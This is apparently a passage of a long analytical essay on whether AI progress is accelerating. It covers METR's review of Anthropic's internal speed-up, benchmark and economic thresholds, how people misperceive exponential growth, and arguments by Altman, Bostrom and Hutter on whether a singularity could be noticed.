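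Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects in informal polls. Users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise describes an earlier self-reported fourfold gain from Mythos Preview as probably too high. If employees are roughly 12 times as productive and the company is roughly twice as fast, employees spend most of the time they save waiting for something else or doing work that adds little to measured progress.

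The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

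METR gives reasons why its figure could be too high or too low in a list of possible errors, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* translates into German. The figure could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. METR found no shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would clearly prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

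### What Anthropic conceded

Anthropic's position changed over 2026. Its February risk report argued that its models did not pose a serious risk through automated research. In a May review, METR (2026) objected that this argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". 80,000 Hours writes that when METR examined the company's private data, the figure was 1.97. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but it gave readers little indication of how close the speed-up was to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In late September, Anthropic still published an estimate of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5.

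By November, Anthropic had changed its assessment in a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public. Pistillo and colleagues write that the company announced it "may soon meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says in its latest filing that it has reached that threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the filing. They are also easier to reconcile if expected progress counts towards the threshold, as it did in the 2024 version of the policy, because a company could then reach it by changing its forecast. McCandlish promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

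The philosopher Toby Ord infers a smaller speedup from the published scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, Ord finds, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and that METR relied mainly on the rest. He describes METR's reasoning fairly, but outsiders cannot check whether the redacted evidence outweighs Ord's point.

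Other critics accept the acceleration but question its cause. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis does not settle how much AI contributed. Anthropic catching up with its rivals may explain part of the acceleration, since its speed-up looks smaller when compared with their models than with its own earlier ones. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced that it was right.

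The index can also miss the progress that matters most to a feedback loop. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that an internal model Anthropic described in August was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Yet the same model did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A company that builds a model mainly to help with research has little reason to improve the model's other skills, so a general index may understate the model's effect on the next one.

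### Naam's comparison with real work

In September 2026, before METR's report appeared, Naam argued that AI capability was rising but that its rate of improvement did not keep increasing. He saw no evidence for the last column of the table above. METR's results don't refute this, because they establish at most one change of slope at one company. METR's remark that some growth rates had recently risen further counts against Naam's view, but the data behind it are not public.

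In his November article, Naam challenges the measures themselves. OpenAI and Google had published how often their models completed real research tasks inside the companies, grouped by task length. From these figures, he calculated that the models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

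Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the particular field can be as much as ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, the benchmark horizons would still be three or four times too long. Naam attributes the rest to real work being messier than benchmark tasks, which a computer must be able to mark as right or wrong.

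A constant gap would matter less than a growing one. If real horizons were always one thirty-third of the benchmark ones, they would still double as often, and at one doubling every four months they would run about 20 months behind. Naam's stronger claim is therefore that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart. This is important evidence, although it covers only four months at one company. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers who trust a better model are likely to give it messier work, which would hide some of the improvement.

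METR had limited its finding to well-specified tasks, and Naam acknowledges that its staff understand the gap and have been working on better benchmarks. 80,000 Hours adds that benchmarks can also understate progress. AI's mathematics scores have not been improving much faster than before, yet AI systems have begun to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. Naam cannot directly test the claim about Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable data on its internal tasks. He calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

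### Thresholds for the world economy

Economic thresholds avoid the dispute over benchmarks, because economists have measured output for a long time and AI companies do not control the figures. But economic growth can lag far behind the technology. The world economy has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, far short of any threshold below.

| Annual growth of world output | Time to double | Where the figure appears |
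|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | Recent growth |
| 19% | 4 years | Christiano's slower doubling |
| 30% | 2.6 years | A common mark for "explosive growth" |
| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's faster doubling |

The 30 per cent threshold became common through work on AI and growth at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, including Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). There is no reason in economic theory to choose 30 per cent over 20 or 40, but 30 per cent is about ten times the present rate, too high for the whole world to reach through a boom or a recovery from a recession.

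In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of how abruptly growth takes off. The test is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If it does, he calls the takeoff slow, though doubling in four years would already be extraordinary. If it doesn't, the world goes from fairly ordinary growth to doubling its output in a year, with little economic warning.

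The hyperbola from the previous section passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. With e = 1, output doubles between eight and four years before the date of infinity, again between four and two years before it, and then in a single year between two years and one year before it. Curves with any other e up to 2 also pass. A curve with a higher e rises too suddenly to complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. A growth equation can therefore lead to infinity and still give years of warning, at least if output follows it closely. Economists could confirm a slow takeoff as soon as a four-year doubling had ended, which with e = 1 is two years before the first one-year doubling begins, but they could confirm a fast takeoff only after output had doubled within a single year.

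The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Whether computers could drive ever faster growth, he argued, depends largely on how well they can replace other inputs, above all labour. A simple production function illustrates why:

Y = (0.3K^ρ + 0.7L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital such as computers, L is labour, and ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose K and L both start at 1, and capital then increases 100-fold while labour stays the same. If substitution is easy (ρ = 0.5), output rises to about 13.7 and would keep rising with more capital. If it is hard (ρ = −1), output rises only to about 1.42, and no amount of capital could raise it above 1.43, because labour has become the bottleneck. Capital's share of income, initially 30 per cent, rises to 81 per cent in the first case and falls to less than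 1 per cent in the second.

Nordhaus used predictions of this type as tests on economic data. If a singularity were near, productivity and wages should be growing faster and faster, capital should be taking a rising share of income, and computers and software should be making up a rising share of capital. Consumers should also be spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. Most of the tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth, in particular, had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and the share of capital made up of computers and software had both risen, but so slowly that he put a singularity about a century away. His data predate the present generation of AI, so they provide little evidence about the effects of recent models, but anyone could repeat the tests on newer figures.

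AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers on how likely it is that global technological improvement would dramatically increase, for example by a factor of ten, as a result of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median answer was 20 per cent within two years of such machines and 80 per cent within thirty years. There is no agreed measure of technological improvement, so researchers who gave the same answer might have imagined very different amounts of change.

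### Choosing the number and the baseline

Once people agree on a measure, a baseline and a numerical threshold, their impressions no longer affect whether the definition is met. However, they still have to choose all three, just as anyone applying the perceptual definition has to choose which observers count and how many must agree.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the multiple used as the threshold. If Epoch's index gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards, a later rate of 30 would be twice the more recent pace and almost four times the earlier one. By the earlier baseline, progress had nearly doubled in speed before Claude could do much research, because reasoning models had already raised the rate. Anthropic's requirement that AI cause the speedup is meant to exclude such cases, but applying it means estimating what would have happened without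 AI, which nobody can observe, instead of comparing two rates.

The start date chosen for the faster period can change the result even more. When Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it came at the next model, Opus 4.6. The first figure is just below Anthropic's threshold of 2 and the second is not far below OpenAI's factor of 5, though both came from the same index and almost the same scores. The higher figure depended heavily on a single new model, so OpenAI's requirement that the faster pace last for several months would have ruled it out at that point. How long to wait is also a choice, and a company that waited for a full year of data before declaring a doubling would announce it only after two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace.

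## How well people perceive the speed of AI progress

Most people judge whether AI is speeding up by what they can see, such as how often new models come out and how quickly they master hard tests, rather than waiting for a year of index scores. The perceptual definition relies on these impressions, so its usefulness depends on how accurate they are.

### Counting releases

Press analyses have cited the shrinking gaps between new models as evidence of acceleration. Shivam repeats a count by Forbes in which Anthropic took 444 days to go from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to reach its next frontier model, and 73 days for the one after that. In 2026 the average gap was about 60 days. OpenAI's gaps shrank from more than 400 days to fewer than 100.

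Anthropic's first gap is so long because the count leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Sonnet models are Anthropic's mid-sized ones, but each of these was the company's strongest model when it came out. The series depends heavily on which models the count includes.

| Claude models counted | Days between releases, March 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|
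| Opus 3, 4, 4.5 and 4.6 | 444, 186, 73 |
| The same, plus 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | 108, 249, 87, 186, 73 |
| The same, plus Opus 4.1 and the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 | 108, 124, 125, 87, 75, 111, 73 |

The steady shortening disappears in the second row. In the third row the gaps shorten only a little, from an average of 119 days for the first three to 87 for the last four, so Anthropic went from a release about every four months to one about every three. In the press series, by contrast, the gap shrinks to a sixth of its original length.

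The press series would also have made a poor forecast. Each gap is about 40 per cent as long as the one before, so the next two should have been about 30 and 12 days. Instead, the gaps between Opus models stayed close to two months. Opus 4.8 appeared on 28 May 2026, Opus 5 in late July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic was therefore releasing Opus models faster than in 2024, which is acceleration in the weak sense, but the pace did not keep rising during the year. (It also released models under other names in those months, and counting them would shorten the gaps again.)

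Leaving out minor updates seems reasonable. In *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), Anthropic calls the model an upgrade to Opus 4 and promises "substantially larger improvements" within weeks. But the 60-day average for 2026 appears to include Opus 4.8, which Anthropic called a "modest but tangible improvement", as Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). If small updates count in 2026 but not in 2025, the gaps will shrink even if nothing else changes.

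A new version number doesn't guarantee a large improvement either. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point more than Anthropic's Fable 5. The analysis that Shivam reports includes a similar warning that version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

Counts that combine several companies appear to show an even sharper acceleration. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) found that the major laboratories together released a frontier model every 38 days in 2023, every 29 days in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 8 in early 2026. If that trend continued, a new one would appear every day by 2029. However, a combined count also depends on the number of companies. If four companies each release a model every 100 days, one appears every 25 days on average; with eight, one appears every 12 or 13 days,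 although no company has sped up. Segreto warns that part of his opening calculation is "a trap" and asks whether the acceleration remains when each company is considered separately.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked a suggestion by Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, that laboratories whose AI helps to improve itself should release models faster over time. It found that releases were speeding up at two laboratories but not at three others. This fits his suggestion, but the two laboratories might also have sped up because they hired more people or divided their progress into smaller releases.

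Progress can be harder to see when it comes in smaller steps. If Epoch's index kept rising by 15 points a year and a new leading model came out every day, each model would score about 0.04 points higher than the last, a difference no user could notice. The number of new systems is therefore weak evidence of acceleration unless someone also measures how much each one improves on the last.

### How long a hard test stays hard

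Progress is also visible in how quickly AI masters tests designed to be hard for it. Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

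ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn to solve unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model scored 0.5 per cent at the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

These results show remarkable progress, but a rapid rise in a test score doesn't show that progress is accelerating. In the formula behind Epoch's index, scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. Suppose capability rises by the same amount every three months. A test might then give these scores:

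5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%

The machines improved at the same rate throughout, but the gains are 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. Someone who watched only the first half would think progress had tripled in speed, while someone who watched only the second would think it was coming to an end.

The lifetimes of successive tests are also hard to compare. If the questions in one test span 30 points of difficulty on an index, and capability rises by 15 points a year, the test lasts about two years. A later test that spans 15 points lasts only one year at the same rate of progress. Developers may work harder on a famous test than on an obscure one. To show acceleration, researchers would have to show that models crossed the same range of difficulty in less time than before, or place different tests on a common scale, as Epoch's index does.

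The testing method can matter too. On the day it scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with different supporting software, which used OpenAI features designed to help the model manage its working memory. A reader who compared July's 30 per cent with the higher figure would overestimate how much the model itself had improved.

### Exponential growth bias

People often underestimate exponential growth even when they have accurate numbers, a tendency psychologists call "exponential growth bias". In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a few years of a growing series and asked them to predict a later value by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

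A typical series runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so five years later the value should be about 22,000. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* summarises the 1975 results with a simple model. If the true series multiplies by e^b each year, people continue it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb). The factor α is usually close to 1, and β is the proportion of the growth rate that people take into account. For most participants, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

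In the example, b is 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, people would multiply by about 1.22 a year and predict roughly 400 instead of 22,000. With a graph, they would predict about 180, hardly more than the last value they saw.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that more data doesn't correct people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. They say that people correctly extend the series by a constant growth factor but underestimate that factor.

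Some of the apparent error may be reasonable. Five numbers fit many curves, and real growth usually levels off, so a person who predicts less than 22,000 may doubt that the trend will last. The press series of Claude releases shows that such doubts can be justified.

People can also misjudge growth that has already happened, which doubts about the future can't explain. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans online to estimate the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March 2020. They remembered nearly linear growth. The participants overestimated the totals for the first three days, underestimated those for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7 per cent on average.

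This experiment is the most relevant to the perceptual definition, because saying that progress has accelerated is a claim about the recent past. If people make the same mistake about AI, they will remember older systems as better than they were and underestimate how far the newest ones have come, and both errors make acceleration harder to see. But people learn about AI by using it as well as from published numbers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how they judge its progress.

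Conservatives underestimated the growth of the virus more than liberals did, at a time when President Trump was playing it down. People may likewise judge the speed of the same AI progress differently depending on whether their sources say that AI is hype or that it is about to change everything.

### How presentation changes the error

People do much better with a series that shrinks. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 21 falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, who had 30 seconds for each. About a quarter of those asked to predict a later value got it roughly right. If the series runs 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, the correct value five years later is 3. By Timmers and Wagenaar's estimates, the median participant would answer about 10, which is more than three times too high. The typical answer for the rising series is about 55 times too low. The early numbers in a falling series already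 cover most of the distance to the answer, which can't be below zero.

When AI model releases speed up exponentially, people should notice the acceleration more easily from the shrinking gaps between releases than from the rising number of models per year. But the choice of which models to count can also produce shrinking gaps, and those are easy to notice too.

Doubling times also help people understand exponential growth. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 infections and asked how many it would have after 30 days. The correct answer was about a million.

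| Wording of the question | Share who underestimated growth | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases grow by 26% a day; how many after 30 days? | 90% | 15,000 |
| Cases double every 3 days; how many after 30 days? | 67% | 256,000 |
| Cases grow by 26% a day; how long until 1 million? | 42% | 30 days (correct) |
| Cases double every 3 days; how long until 1 million? | 21% | 30 days (correct) |

This evidence suggests that people would judge the growth of AI time horizons better if told that horizons double every four months and asked when models will manage a month-long task than if told the annual growth rate. But a constant doubling time can make progress look steady, even though the horizon grows by more hours each year.

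People tend to underestimate exponential growth even when they see it in a graph. *Is my visualization better than yours?* notes that the news media often showed the spread of the coronavirus in graphs, but the public and government officials still tended to misperceive it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers looked at 20 days of cases of an invented virus and predicted day 30. They underestimated the growth even though they had been living through a pandemic. They underestimated it more on linear scales than on logarithmic ones, where each step up the axis multiplies the value. METR's chart of time horizons comes with either kind of axis, so the version readers see may affect how much they underestimate the growth.

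Schonger and Sele found that participants who knew about the bias still drastically underestimated growth. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports an experiment in which people strongly overestimated the accuracy of their estimates, even though they were paid for accuracy.

Short, specific help can work better than general awareness. Lammers and colleagues told some participants that cases were doubling every three days and warned them that many people forget this, which partly corrected their perception of growth over the previous week. In another test, everyone learned the doubling time, but some participants also had to estimate four intermediate values before estimating the total after 15 days. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of participants who estimated only the total. Informed observers of AI could similarly work through a trend one doubling at a time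 instead of relying on intuition.

### Getting used to new abilities

People may also stop noticing what machines can do. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that the experience was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). His impression fits habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated stimulus. Someone astonished by a chatbot's first fluent answer, for example, may barely notice later ones. But this is one executive's impression, and another explanation is that little weird had happened.

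People can notice acceleration even as they get used to each new AI system. Suppose they judge each new system against the one they were using a year earlier. If progress is a steady 15 points a year on some scale, every new system seems equally impressive. If progress rises to 30 points a year, the improvement they notice doubles. Acceleration becomes hard to see only if people also get used to the pace and come to expect larger and larger improvements, or if they forget how limited the old systems were.

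A related habit, often called the "AI effect", is to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with an early version of this idea, that AI is whatever machines haven't done yet. People who think this way will always see machines failing at the tasks they think require real intelligence, however quickly that list of tasks changes.

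Moving the line can still be reasonable. Hofstadter expected in the same book that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could do little except play chess, which showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence, so people were right to take it off the list. Moving the line hides progress when people do it for every task without asking whether machines are gaining abilities that a good test would include.

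Steady progress can also feel like a leap. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an AI fails the job if it gets any step wrong. If it does each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, it completes about 35 per cent of the jobs. At 95 per cent accuracy per step it completes about 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes about 90 per cent. A person who gave up on the tool when its accuracy per step was 90 per cent and tried it again at 99 per cent would think it had suddenly started to work.

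The most common errors probably vary with the observer. People who seldom use AI are more likely to miss gradual improvement, then exaggerate it when they suddenly encounter it. Those who follow every release are more likely to mistake frequent news for faster progress, or to grow so used to new abilities that only a very large one seems worth mentioning.

### Forecasts and opinion polls

Experts' forecasts suggest that they too have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters predicted how AI would perform on several tests. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores models achieved on three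 other tests by June 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

These errors show that experts expected too little progress. They don't show that progress accelerated, because someone who predicts gains of 5 points a year will be too low even if the gains are a steady 15. They also don't show that the experts misperceived the pace at the time, since a person may know how fast a field is moving and still expect it to slow down. But repeated errors in the same direction are a reason to doubt an expert who claims that nothing unusual is happening. Benchmarks also measure the part of AI progress that computers can grade most easily, so the experts may have been more accurate about its practical effects.

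Many opinion polls about the speed of AI development measure how fast people want it to be, rather than how fast they think it is. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72 per cent of American voters wanted AI development to slow down and 8 per cent wanted it to speed up. In the 2025 Axios Harris Poll, 77 per cent of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs.

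Epoch's index began to rise faster in April 2024, between the two polls, but the results don't show whether the public noticed, because the polls used different questions, neither of which was about a change of pace. The answer "too fast" is also ambiguous. It may mean that AI is improving quickly, that the law is changing slowly, or that any progress in this direction is unwelcome. To poll people on the perceptual definition, researchers would have to ask whether AI is improving faster than it was in a specific earlier year, and repeat the same question for several years.

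### Whether attention accelerates instead

In February 2026, Cam Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, half-jokingly calculated the date of the singularity to the millisecond. He collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
- the amount of text a model processes per dollar
- the gaps between major releases
- the number of AI papers about "emergence", the appearance of unexpected abilities in larger models
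- the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot

Pedersen fitted a hyperbola, the curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to each series and varied that date to find the best fit. For four of the series, the fit kept improving as the date moved further into the future. A hyperbola with a very distant date is almost a straight line, so a line fitted these series at least as well. Only the count of papers on emergence had a best-fitting date, which was a Tuesday in 2034. When Pedersen removed that series, the result jumped to the end of whatever range of dates he searched.

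Pedersen concluded that machines were improving steadily while human excitement about them accelerated. His data can't show that the improvement was steady. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so they had little room left to curve upwards. The Copilot series had only two data points, which a curve of this kind can always fit perfectly. He also took the logarithm of the text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth. Pedersen admits most of these weaknesses. After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, he corrected them and got the same date for the singularity, because MMLU had no influence on it.

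The curve for emergence papers is also weak evidence. Pedersen compared hyperbolas with straight lines but not with exponentials, and a hyperbola fitted to exponential growth would also have given a finite date. Near any given moment, a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2/g years bends as sharply as an exponential growing at a continuous rate g. If the number of papers grew by 25 per cent a year, g would be about 0.22, and the best-fitting date would fall roughly nine years after the middle of the data. The fit therefore shows that the count was curving upwards, which could happen because the field was growing or because "emergence" had become a fashionable word.

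Attention to AI could accelerate even if the best systems improved at a constant rate. A striking result leads to news stories, the stories bring in researchers and investors, and the newcomers produce more results and more stories. Each step would make AI seem to be moving faster. This attention could also have real effects on society. Pedersen notes that employers cited AI for over 55,000 of the 1.1 million layoffs announced in the United States in 2025, and that companies were reported to be cutting jobs because of what AI might later be able to do.

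Epoch found that three of its four measures of capability had sped up, which is evidence that attention to AI was not the only thing accelerating. But attention can keep accelerating after capability has settled into a faster, steady pace. Suppose capability rises by 8 points a year, then by a steady 15, while the number of articles about AI doubles every year. People who judge by the articles will be right that progress is faster than it used to be, but wrong if they think it is still speeding up, and the growing coverage will reinforce that mistake.

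## Whether people inside a singularity could recognise it in time

Several writers doubt that a real singularity would be so dramatic that people would notice it despite misjudging the pace of AI. They argue that change is gradual compared with people's lives, and that people judge each new thing by what they have recently got used to, so no moment stands out as the beginning. If they are right, a real singularity might never meet the perceptual definition while it was happening.

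### Altman's smooth curve

The best-known version of the argument is Altman's (2025) blog post "The Gentle Singularity". Altman writes that people who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it can write a beautiful novel, so "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He argues that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is one smooth curve. He therefore expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit" and to feel "impressive but manageable" to those living through it.

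Yet the essay opens by announcing that the takeoff has already started, which would be hard to know if no moment stood out. Altman can hold both views if he worked out from research results what he couldn't feel in daily life. He even suggests a way for readers to do the same, which is to think back to 2020 and imagine how a forecast of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded. The exercise works because it skips the five years in which people got used to each step. The argument therefore shows at most that people inside a singularity wouldn't feel it. They could still find out from records, though convincing others might be harder. Social media users hotly debated Altman's announcement, according to Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*

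The premise that change is gradual was true for most of history. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the economy took to double in each era. The last column below converts them into growth over sixty years, roughly a lifetime.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth in sixty years |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 0.02% |
| Farming | 900 years | 5% |
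| Industry | 15 years | 16-fold |

No forager or farmer could have noticed this kind of growth. People in the industrial era would almost certainly have noticed it over a lifetime, but perhaps not in any one month. Hanson thinks superhuman machines could shorten the economy's doubling time to a month or even a week. Doubling every month would multiply output by 4,096 in a year, which nobody would experience as gradual. So whether the premise holds depends on how fast the singularity is.

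The other premise, that people judge by recent experience, is habituation again, and it hides strong acceleration only if people's memories shorten as quickly as the doubling time. In the earlier example, a hyperbola starts by growing at 10 per cent a year and reaches infinity at year 10. People who remember only the past 12 months would see growth of 20 per cent in the fifth year, 50 per cent in the eighth and 100 per cent in the ninth, so even they could tell that growth was getting faster. To miss this, five weeks before the end they would have to compare the present with five weeks earlier and forget everything before that.

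Altman says that most of us are already "pretty used to" digital intelligence. thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, asks who "us" refers to, and thinks that people who seem used to AI are mostly ignoring it. They take up a few easy uses and don't notice how much more it could do, so they are in a worse position to judge its progress than people who have got used to it. thezvi also argues that building a superintelligence would make the world look strange, but being close to building one wouldn't. Daily life in 2025 would therefore have looked normal whether the singularity turned out to be gentle or violent.

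In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. His conclusion differs from Kelly's, but his reason is much the same, that every moment on an exponential seems to be the turning point. If doubling times are shrinking, however, measurements can show it, and people may need only a year or two of hindsight.

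### Bostrom's event horizon

When Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, Bostrom compared entering it to falling into a black hole. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his remarks to Business Insider. Someone who falls in will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, but from their own perspective "everything still seems the same as before". On this view, we may not be able to know exactly when we enter the singularity.

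A person falling into a large enough black hole would not feel themselves cross the horizon. Gravity there pulls harder on their feet than on their head, and the difference is about c²h/r², where c is the speed of light, h the person's height and r the radius of the horizon. For a black hole of ten solar masses, r is about 30 kilometres and the difference is some 20 million times the Earth's gravity. For the one at the centre of our galaxy, which has about four million solar masses, the difference is roughly a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, too small to feel. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post that compares Kurzweil's singularity to a horizon, says that to someone falling in, the horizon always appears to be further down.

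Even so, Bostrom's traveller could calculate r and work out when she had crossed the event horizon if she knew the black hole's mass. Nobody has a similar formula for AI. However, an event horizon marks a point of no return, while the perceptual definition is about acceleration. People could notice the acceleration without knowing whether they had passed a point of no return, just as a canoeist can tell that a river is speeding up without knowing where it becomes impossible to paddle back. Hutter thinks a singularity may already be unavoidable, and adds that whether we have passed the point of no return depends partly on how much free will one attributes to people and societies.

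Vinge also expected the singularity to "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs" as it came closer, but thought its arrival might still be a great surprise.

### Hutter's participants and outsiders

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter worked out in more detail what different observers would see. He imagined a society of software minds living in a virtual world while ordinary people watch from outside.

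Suppose engineers use all their new computing power to speed up the virtual world, including the minds in it. The participants would notice nothing inside that world, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up by the same factor. If the speed doubled after every year they experienced, their first year would take one year of real time, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, so an endless future would fit into two years of real time. They could detect the change only by looking at the outside world, where events would seem to slow down. During their eleventh year, an outside clock would advance by less than nine hours.

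If the engineers instead used the extra computing power to add more minds, no individual would become faster. The society might become far more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but Hutter doesn't think this is certain. Even if it happened, individual members would not experience the increase.

Outsiders would see more, at least at first. They would watch the virtual society speed up, and for a while they could record it and study the recordings in slow motion, with a growing delay. Later it might look like noise to them, partly because, Hutter argues, an advanced society would have strong motives to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Outsiders could still measure some crude physical properties of the computers, but Hutter doubts that they would still connect these with intelligence.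 All this assumes a fixed amount of matter. If the computers kept taking over more matter, outsiders would certainly notice, because they would compete with the machines for resources and lose.

Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, and asks whether one has really happened if neither group experiences it. Under the perceptual definition, there would have been no singularity. Hutter's own definitions allow a more natural answer, which is that an intelligence explosion could still have happened. He defines a singularity as infinite change in an *observable* quantity, but an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, which needs no observer.

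His result is less damaging to the perceptual definition than it first appears, because people today are outsiders. AI systems get faster while human brains, the length of a day and the time it takes to raise a child stay the same. Hutter points out that a uniform speed-up has no effect only if there is no external clock, and people have many such clocks. A company where AI makes everyone twice as fast could resemble the participants' situation, since an employee who compared herself with her colleagues would see no change. But she could still tell from the calendar that projects were taking half as long.

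### Adams, Shalizi and the nineteenth century

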